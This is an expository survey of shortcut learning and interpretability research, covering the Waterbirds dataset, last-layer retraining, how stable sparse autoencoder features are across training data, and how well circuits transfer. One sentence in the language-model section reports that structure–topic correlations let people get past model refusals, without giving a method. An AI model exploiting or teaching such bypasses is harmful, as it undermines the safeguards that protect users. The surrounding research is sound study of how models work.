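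Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for a very wide network with one hidden ReLU layer: the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, where α is the feature's availability and μ is its average distance from zero within a class. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 to a μ of 1.04, so the network favors the less predictive feature if it is more than about 24% more available. The rule gives the direction of the preference but not its size, and the simulations that used a predictivity of 0.85 made the shortcut 64 times as available.

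In images, availability can mean size. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network relied on the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. This may be one reason classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a picture than the object does.

### Ease and order of learning

When two features compete to predict one label, their availability affects which one a network uses. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed this competition by training networks to output both features. Each input was 32 binary numbers. The easy feature was the value of one of them, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The two features were independent, and the networks learned both perfectly.

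The networks nevertheless represented the features very unequally. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard feature explained only about 5%. Part of this gap arose because the networks learned the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more of the variance. Another part arose because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways, which can spread the feature's variance over several patterns of activity.

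Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Networks did not always represent the easier feature more strongly. Plain convolutional networks and ResNets both learned colour more easily than shape. The plain networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape more strongly in the same images.

A feature that accounts for a small share of the variance can still be important and separable. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between inputs with and without each feature, then shifted activations along that direction. Shifting along the easy feature's direction could reverse every answer about the easy feature without changing any answer about the hard one. Shifting along the hard feature's direction likewise changed only answers about the hard feature, unless the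 shift was extremely large. The two features therefore had separable directions, even though most individual neurons responded to the easy feature and many of those also carried information about the hard one. This is close to a double dissociation, but the researchers shifted the features rather than removing them.

An analysis of only the directions of greatest variance could miss the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two such directions, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one.

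The imbalance can also lead to a shortcut in a later task. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

### Waterbirds

The standard dataset for studying shortcuts in images is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, and a network must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of each type appear on the matching background in the training data, while the test data splits each type evenly between the backgrounds.

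The training set has 4,795 images. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) and *Mind the GAP* (2024) give the same counts for the four pairings.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Bird and background have a correlation of about 0.87, but all four pairings occur, though two are rare. These are the four corners in Dorrell and colleagues' condition, so their theorem predicts that an optimal network would represent bird and background in separate neurons.

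The prediction depends heavily on the 56 waterbirds on land. Code each variable as 0 or 1, and consider a neuron with a weight w₁ on the bird and a much smaller weight w₂ of the opposite sign on the background. The theorem's inequality gives separate neurons an advantage in activity cost of only about

2|w₁w₂| × 56/4,795

or roughly 0.023|w₁w₂|. If the 56 images are removed, the inequality fails for some other weights, and the theorem predicts mixed neurons.

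This application of the theorem is an untested inference. Dorrell and colleagues did not study Waterbirds, and the accuracy figures from experiments on it do not measure whether single neurons mix bird and background. Unlike the autoencoders in the theorem, a Waterbirds classifier only has to classify the bird, so the most efficient accurate network might not represent the background at all.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet that classified every training image correctly. Its test accuracy averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. They then made the L2 penalty on the weights so strong that the network could no longer fit every training image. Average test accuracy was still 95.7%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing. The network had in effect lost accuracy on a rare group, much as Dorrell and colleagues' networks did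 on a rare corner when errors were penalised only lightly. With the same strong penalty, training to minimise the loss on the worst group raised that group's test accuracy to 84.6%.

### Retraining the last layer

Low accuracy on the rare pairings could mean that the network lacks bird features or that it has them but relies too much on the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They trained ResNets on versions of Waterbirds in which bird and background matched in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They tested the networks on ordinary test images and on images of the same kinds of birds on a plain grey background.

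| Matching pairs in training | Worst group, ordinary background | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The stronger correlation made misleading backgrounds much more harmful but hardly affected recognition of birds on a grey background. Even the network trained without any mismatched pairs could recognise the birds.

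Kirichenko and colleagues then froze every layer of a standard Waterbirds network except the last, which computes the class scores as weighted sums of features. They trained a new last layer on held-out images with equal numbers of each pairing. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The information needed to recognise the birds must already have been in the frozen layers.

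These networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned their bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed the intended feature, which was harder to recognise. When the halves always matched in training, the networks got 0% of images right in the worst group of mismatched images. But a new linear classifier could still use their features to tell 7s from 9s and coats from dresses in the bottom half, though it was much less successful with cars and trucks. When 1% or 5% of the training images had mismatched halves, the classifier did almost as well as possible in all three cases.

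A network can fail to represent the intended feature if the training data never separates it from a much easier shortcut. A few examples that separated the two were enough for the network to represent the intended feature, even when its decisions still relied more on the shortcut.

Retraining the last layer doesn't always solve the problem. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data the method could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained models were still susceptible to shortcuts.

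### What balancing the data changes

If the network has already learned the intended feature, balancing the training data might mainly change how the last layer uses it. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the share of examples from rare groups, both when training the whole network and when retraining only the last layer. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data was better balanced than the original training data.

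A retrained network's accuracy on the worst group was also close to that of a network trained from the start on data with the same balance. Across levels of balance, the two accuracies correlated above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. If balanced data had produced much better features, training the whole network on it should have given clearly higher accuracy. These networks were pretrained, though, so balancing might improve features more in a network trained from scratch.

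In other settings, changing the data does alter the representation. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) used tissue images in which the hospital was a shortcut for the diagnosis, with only 100 training images from the rarer class. Adding a moderate number of images from the common class made the four combinations of diagnosis and hospital form more distinct clusters and improved accuracy. Adding many more lowered accuracy. Even with clearer features, the network still relied on the hospital, which it could now also represent more clearly.

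The diversity of training data may matter more than its quantity. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), image models lost between 27% and 95% of their accuracy on combinations of properties they hadn't seen in training. They did better when trained on more distinct values of each property, even with the same number of images.

Balanced data is also less effective if the intended feature and the shortcut have overlapping directions. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial activations

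x = Tu + Nv + ε

where T is the property a probe should read, N is a nuisance, u and v are their directions, and ε is noise. To measure sensitivity to the nuisance, the experimenters changed N alone and recorded how the probe responded. When u and v were at right angles, sensitivity was about 0 if T and N were unrelated in the probe's training data, and about 0.75 if they agreed 90% of the time. Balancing the data was therefore enough to prevent the shortcut.

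When u and v overlapped, probes became sensitive to the nuisance N even after balanced training. Across the range of overlaps, standard probes' sensitivity to N rose by more than 0.8, while their ability to read T changed by at most 0.03. A probe can therefore be highly accurate and still depend on N. This experiment used a weak signal. In real restaurant reviews, where T was easier to read, one common type of probe was affected much less.

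### Shortcuts in language models

Some shortcuts in language models can be traced to specific parts of the network. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts for predicting whether a review was positive or negative. They found attention heads that focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off these heads reduced the shortcut's effect. The heads are good candidates for a module if the model can still judge reviews by their content without them.

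Other shortcuts come from ordinary training data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject area, and that people can exploit these correlations to get past refusals. The link to training data is speculative for GPT-4o and Llama 4 because the experimenters could not confirm what data those models were trained on. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), deliberately introduced correlations caused confident, consistent errors that detectors missed, including those based on internal probes. The errors persisted in larger models.

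Written reasoning can also contain shortcuts. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) trained models on worked solutions in which an irrelevant signal agreed with the answer, such as whether the final answer appeared at an even or odd position. When the signal no longer matched the answer, the models often followed the signal. A recursive model, which receives only the part of the calculation it is working on, did not have access to the signal.

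Changing the data can reduce such problems, but the effect on internal structure is less clear. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) balanced a set of logic problems so that simple properties, such as token counts, predicted the answers less well, though more complex combinations of properties could still predict them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with shortcuts that were not in those examples, but somewhat reduced overall performance. This suggests that the models learned something more general than to ignore particular cues, but the improvement could come from new features or from better use of existing ones.

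### Why the errors do not identify modules

Reliance on a shortcut shows that a network represents the shortcut in some form, but not whether the shortcut and the intended feature are in separate modules. In the earlier example, the decision b + 2g came from one neuron for the bird and one for the background. Two mixed neurons, b + g and b − g, can produce exactly the same decision:

1.5(b + g) − 0.5(b − g) = b + 2g

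Both networks make the same errors, and retraining the last layer can correct either one.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a Waterbirds network's class scores were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The bird and the background therefore contribute almost independently to the answer, but this doesn't show that they occupy separate neurons, because in the example the contributions add up in both networks.

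Some evidence suggests that background information is spread widely within a network. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, changed the background texture in photographs of birds and compared four blocks of an image network's units. The change left a recognisable trace in every block. This rules out a single location for background information, but each block could still contain some neurons that respond only to background.

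Shu also reduced the response of 384 units in another image model by 10%. This increased the effect of a background change on one comparison between classes and reduced it on another, although both changes were tiny. The same units can therefore strengthen a shortcut in one decision and weaken it in another, so labeling them from a single task is risky.

A direct test of modularity would be to train networks to report both the bird and the background, with and without the 56 waterbirds on land, under the penalties that Dorrell and colleagues' theorem assumes. Removing the neurons or subspaces thought to encode each variable would then show whether these rare pairings determine how the network separates the two variables.

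## Whether sparse autoencoder features hold on other data

In Waterbirds, researchers know in advance which variables to look for, bird and background, but they have no such list for a language model. Many therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's activations and treat the directions it learns as candidate features. However, those directions may depend on the SAE's training data as well as on the model.

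### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites an activation vector h from one layer of the model as a sum of a few learned directions:

z = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. There are far more latents than dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 latents for a layer with 2,304 dimensions. Text passes through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and training adjusts the SAE's weights to minimise

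‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty that keeps most latents at zero. TopK SAEs replace the L1 penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest activations. The usual measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance, the share of the variation in h that ĥ reproduces.

To find out what a latent responds to, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and have a language model write a description. They then check whether the description predicts which new passages activate the latent. A good description is evidence about the latent, but it does not establish that the latent corresponds to a feature of the model.

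### Three datasets behind one finding

Suppose a researcher reports that a certain latent detects requests the model will refuse. Three datasets could limit this finding.

- The model's own training data limits which features exist to be found, since a property that was rare in training may be entangled with others or missing.
- The SAE's training data is the text that passed through the finished model while the SAE was learning. It limits which of the model's features get a latent.
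- The data for checking is the text on which the researcher describes and tests the latent. A latent that looks like a refusal detector in a thousand chats may also respond to chemistry homework, if none of those chats contained any.

These datasets often differ. For example, a developer may train a model on web text and then on chats, while the available SAE was trained only on web text and the researcher tests it on exam questions. The layout of a prompt can also matter. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 27 pretrained SAEs on 1,000 prompts and found that adding context or a formatting wrapper changed the active latents more than small local edits did.

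### Web text or chats

A small experiment from 2024 varied the SAE's training data and kept the model fixed. The researchers trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a model with half a billion parameters. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens. One was trained on web text from the Pile and the other on conversations with chatbots. The table also gives the loss recovered, which is 100% if the model predicts text as well from the SAE's reconstruction as from the original activations, and 0% if it predicts no better than with the activations set to zero.

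| SAE trained on | Tested on | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Web text | Chats | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Chats | Web text | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| Web text | Web text | 80.8% | 97.1% |

The SAE trained on web text and the one trained on chat data each did somewhat worse on the other's data, but the differences were modest. The differences were much larger for the refusal direction, a feature that matters for safety. This direction is the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones, so finding it doesn't require an SAE. The researchers measured how well each SAE could reconstruct the direction from a limited number of latents. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to reconstruct it better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

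They then trained two more SAEs on the base model, the version before chat training. The one trained on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, so for this task the SAE's training data mattered more than which version of the model it was trained on.

The experiment used one very small model and trained each SAE with only one random seed. But chats did better than web text on both versions of the model, so a lucky seed is a less likely explanation.

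### Which features get a latent

The researchers suggested that harmful requests are too rare in web text to be worth one of the SAE's latents. A short calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a feature is present on a share p of tokens, where it adds a vector of length a at right angles to everything else. Without a latent for it, the SAE's average loss is higher by pa². With one, the best activation is a − λ/2, and the latent lowers the average loss by

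p(a − λ/2)²

provided that a is larger than λ/2. An SAE with a limited number of latents does best to use them where this saving is largest. If a feature is present on 1% of tokens in chats and 0.01% in web text, a latent for it saves a hundred times as much on chats.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, the most common of which could appear thousands of times as often as the rarest. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, so an SAE can score well on reconstruction while missing most of the features.

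Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more hopeful account of the same tendency. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an SAE of limited width recovers the most prevalent features in its training data, and that wider SAEs add rarer ones. SAEs trained on different text should therefore share the features that are prevalent in both. Between pairs of SAEs trained on five kinds of text, 26 to 59% of features matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, mostly 0% matched. These SAEs came from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and the proportions may differ in models that generate text.

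Widening an SAE or narrowing its training data can help with rare features. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an SAE with about 16,000 latents had no label containing "Croatian" or "Slavic", and it found none of the correlations planted in a set of documents. SAEs with about 65,000 latents found some of them. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs for the same models.

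What an SAE learns also depends on which features occur together in its training data. If two features always do, reconstruction alone gives no reason to separate them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Weaker correlations can distort the latents. In a toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), latents for features that were positively correlated with another feature absorbed part of that feature's direction, while latents for uncorrelated features did not absorb other features' directions.

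In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives a condition that the latents of an optimal SAE must meet. For two latents, let c be the cosine similarity of their directions, and rescale the second latent's activation to have mean 0 and minimum −1. Then −c must lie within the range of values the second latent's rescaled activation takes while the first latent is inactive.

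Suppose that in the SAE's training data, apologies occur only in a chatbot's replies. Whenever a latent for "chatbot reply" is inactive, a latent for "apology" is inactive too, so its rescaled value is always −1. The condition then requires c = 1, so an optimal SAE could have these two latents only if they pointed in the same direction. It might instead have one latent for replies that apologise and one for replies that don't. Adding letters in which people apologise would provide apologies outside chatbot replies and allow separate latents for "chatbot reply" and "apology".

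This is a variant of range independence, the property that determined whether neurons separated variables in the what-where networks. Here it applies to the SAE's data, and the model stays the same. Latents from real SAEs met Dorrell's conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them on datasets further from it.

### Two SAEs trained on the same text

SAEs can also differ when their data is identical. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

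By this standard, SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE. Some of these latents had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The shared proportion fell with SAE width and rose with longer training.

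A latent that is missing from an SAE trained on other data might therefore also be missing from a second SAE trained on the original data. Any comparison between datasets needs a baseline that compares SAEs trained on the same data.

The disagreement may be less serious than it looks from the percentages. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent reappeared. Most latents recurred in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity.

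The subspaces spanned by unstable latents largely recurred across SAEs, even though the individual latents did not. Different SAEs had apparently divided the same region of activation space along different directions. Similarly, in earlier experiments with mixed neurons, a variable had a subspace but no dedicated neuron.

More training data also makes latents more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The proportions of shared latents for Gemma 2 2B are below, with "shared" defined as before. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that chooses the largest activations across a batch of tokens.

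| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but most latents still had no close match. Reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE's latents have stabilized.

The table doesn't show how closely two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens would match each other, so 28.9% may be closer to the highest achievable match than it looks. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs with different seeds would probably match less well.

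Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples eventually learn the same latents. One condition is that both samples come from the same distribution, so the proof doesn't cover SAEs trained on web text and on chats. Even within web text, when they picked activations to be as far apart as possible instead of at random, automatic descriptions usually scored better, but reconstruction got worse.

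An SAE's latents may be less stable across random seeds when it is trained on text unfamiliar to the model. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Pythia 2.8B, which was not instruction-tuned. SAEs trained from two different seeds shared 29% of their latents when trained on text the model had generated, and 13 to 22% when trained on instruction datasets. In other models, however, self-generated text was no better than ordinary web text.

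### A base model's SAE on chat activations

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature Drift* that SAEs trained on web text mostly still work on chat models. They trained SAEs on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using 2 billion tokens of web text. Switching the test text from web pages to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3 points, so the change of data again had a larger effect than the change of model. The exceptions were the two Qwen 2.5 models, whose SAEs got very little worse in either step, perhaps because the base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

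Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones, which they call feature drift. To test this, they ran base and chat models on the same web text and examined the tokens where the two models' activations differed most. On these tokens, the overlap between the two models' sets of active latents was between 0.1 and 0.5, where 1 means identical sets. The SAEs still reconstructed the chat model's activations fairly well. Some change in the active latents was to be expected, because the researchers selected tokens where the activations differed most.

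The base model's SAE did less well on the refusal direction, which is a harder test. In Gemma 2 2B, the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model could be combined into a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the refusal direction. That accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The 64 latents that responded most in the base model reached 0.34, and the two sets shared only 5 latents. Part of this difference could come from the prompts, because the chat model received its usual conversation format and the base model received a plain one.

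Feature drift is compatible with the 2024 result. Refusal accounts for little of the total variance in chat activations, so a web-text SAE can reconstruct most of those activations while representing refusal poorly. Drift also means that a latent's description from web text may no longer be accurate in the chat model, even if its direction is still useful.

### One concept in five kinds of question

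*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the third dataset, the one for checking. The researchers looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. They searched using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them, half of which the passage doesn't answer. They then tested the best latents on four other datasets: similar questions about short passages, yes-or-no questions, equations that might contain an undefined variable, and questions about the age of a person who may not be famous.

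The best latents were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, while linear probes trained directly on the model's activations were right about 90% of the time. On the other datasets, the latents ranged from almost random to better than the probes. In the later of the two layers tested, several latents did well on equations and a few did well on the short passages and famous people, but they did badly on yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but not elsewhere. Rewording the prompt made little difference, so the problem was the kind of question.

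When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found an SAE latent with over 80% accuracy on every one. These latents differed from those found by searching on SQuAD, so a researcher who looked only at SQuAD would have missed them.

The linear probes, which don't use an SAE, also transferred unevenly and did badly on the questions about famous people, so the SAE may not be the reason one concept was split into several. The model may not have a single feature for answerability. Noticing an undefined variable and failing to recognise a name are quite different operations, which the researchers grouped into one category. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also reported a negative result when they tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples.

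### Missing from the SAE or absent from the model

When a latent appears in an SAE trained on one dataset but not in one trained on another, the second SAE may have missed a feature that the model has, or the latent may reflect a pattern in the first dataset that the model doesn't use.

The refusal direction is good evidence that SAEs miss features. Researchers can compute it without an SAE, and Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which erasing it stopped a model from refusing. The web-text SAE represented it poorly even though the model contained it. In a weaker example cited by O'Neill and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. The model might store some boroughs as combinations of other features, so a missing latent doesn't necessarily mean the SAE missed a feature.

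The strongest evidence for the other reading comes from untrained models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced all the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. In many settings, descriptions of the resulting latents scored about as well as descriptions of latents from the trained models. Scores fell to nearly chance when each occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector, so that the activations no longer carried consistent information about the text.

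A network with random weights still passes on which words it received, so an SAE can find latents for those words. In trained models, latents in later layers were more abstract and responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. A latent for a single word is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned, and a latent for an idea that many different words can express is better evidence.

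Success at editing a model's behavior is not decisive evidence either. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose latents had to stay close to their random starting directions. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

To separate the two readings, a researcher could first look for the feature without an SAE, using labelled examples from both kinds of text. If removing the direction found this way changes the relevant behavior on both kinds, and removing random directions of similar size does not, then the model has the feature. The researcher could then keep the model fixed and train SAEs on data with increasing shares of the topic, using several seeds for each share. If limited capacity was the problem, a latent for the feature should appear once the topic is common enough, and its direction should agree with the one from the labelled examples.

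The opposite experiment keeps the SAE's data fixed and changes what the model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues' language models would suit it well, because some were trained with text on dangerous biology and others without it. One could train SAEs on a model of each kind, using the same biology text. Latents that appeared in both models would reflect the text or abilities the models share. Latents that recurred across seeds only in the unfiltered model would be good candidates for knowledge it had learned. The 2024 refusal experiment also compared two models on the same text, but they were the base and chat versions of one model and had the same pretraining.

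## Whether circuits hold on other inputs and in other models

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a given behaviour. It concerns how the model produces an answer, whereas a latent is evidence about what the model represents. Researchers find circuits using particular prompts in a particular model, so a circuit may not explain the behaviour on other prompts or in a model trained on other text.

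### How researchers find a circuit

Circuit researchers treat a language model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge runs from one component to a later one that uses its output. GPT-2 Small has roughly ten thousand edges and Llama-3.1-8B has roughly a million.

The search for a circuit uses pairs of prompts with different answers. "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom handed a cup to" should continue with "Anna". If Anna hands over the cup instead, the answer is "Tom". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt but sends the value from the second prompt along one edge. If the model's preference for "Anna" over "Tom" shrinks, that edge matters. Testing every edge of a large model this way takes too long, so many methods estimate the effects from gradients. They average each edge's score over all the prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges.

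To check the result, researchers calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

m is the average margin by which the model scores the right answer above the altered prompt's answer. G is the full model, C is the model when every edge outside the circuit carries values from the altered prompt, and ∅ is the model when all edges carry those values. If the margin is 4 in the full model, −4 with every edge replaced and 2.4 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 6.4/8, or 0.8, which is a commonly used minimum. A circuit can score above 1 if the edges outside it lower the full model's margin, and below 0 if its margin is lower than when every edge is replaced.

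### One circuit for two tasks

A circuit can be highly faithful without being a single mechanism, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrate in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two tasks, adding two numbers and entity binding (EB). In EB, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them. They looked for a circuit on each task and another on an equal mixture of the two, with each circuit containing 5% of the model's edges.

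| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits are nearly useless on each other's tasks, so the model apparently solves the tasks in different ways. The circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. It is mostly the two single-task circuits combined, with 28% of its edges in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

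Averaging makes this possible. Suppose one edge has an importance of 1 for addition and 0 for entity binding, and another has an importance of 0.3 for both. On an even mixture of the two tasks, the first edge averages 0.5 and the second 0.3, so the first ranks higher. The strongest edges for each task therefore get into the circuit even if no prompt needs all of them. Faithfulness measures only whether the remaining edges are enough, so including edges that half the prompts don't use doesn't lower the score.

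These percentages also show that circuits with many different edges can be equally faithful on the same task. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, but it is just as faithful on addition. The model could apparently do without the other 57% or use other edges in their place.

A single task can also involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by using three names instead of two or changing active sentences to passive ones. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they ran each variant's circuit on the other variant and tested whether it worked about as well as the other variant's own circuit. Both circuits passed in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27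 on questions about the eighth.

The seven pairs are the best evidence of different mechanisms within a task. Where only one circuit passes, one mechanism may include the other. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for them before searching for circuits. This grouping fully separated prompts from different tasks and mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs. For the remaining pairs, the circuits found from these groups were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups of prompts.

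### Different circuits for the same work

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and infer two mechanisms from two circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested for this by varying how common the prompt's words were in the model's training data. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. After A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, the answer is D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, matched for word length, or from a mixture of all four. Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), 75 in total.

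In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models, and in four of them the circuits for rarer words were larger. Someone who compared only edges might conclude that the models have special mechanisms for rare words.

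Makou and colleagues tested what the band-specific edges do by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding those found in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 point. Across the five models, 81% to 97% of the benefit transferred.

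They also replaced the model's internal state on one prompt with its state on another. In every model except the smallest, the answer followed the new state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six of the models, removing the attention heads from the last three layers impaired copying but not recall, and removing the feed-forward blocks from those layers did the reverse. This double dissociation established, before they searched for circuits, that the two mechanisms were separate.

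| Comparison | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Benefit that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, largest Pythia model | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Copying and recall, small transformers | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

This is good evidence that these models do not have separate circuits for copying rare and common words. The prediction did settle later for rare words, 78 to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61 to 72% for common ones. In a smaller test on subject–verb agreement, circuits with different edges also mostly performed the same function. However, the method treats each attention head as a unit, so it would miss any specialisation for rare words inside a head.

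Rai and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Makou and colleagues, because a third name or a longer list can change what the model has to compute, while a rarer word leaves the copying rule unchanged. Both groups learned more from testing circuits on other inputs than from counting the edges that circuits shared.

### How the comparison affects the verdict

A circuit's score depends on which edges the researcher leaves intact. The strict test keeps only the selected edges. A looser and more common test keeps every outgoing edge from any component with at least one selected edge. For the edges common to all conditions in the largest Pythia model, Makou and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 12% with the strict test and 97% with the looser one.

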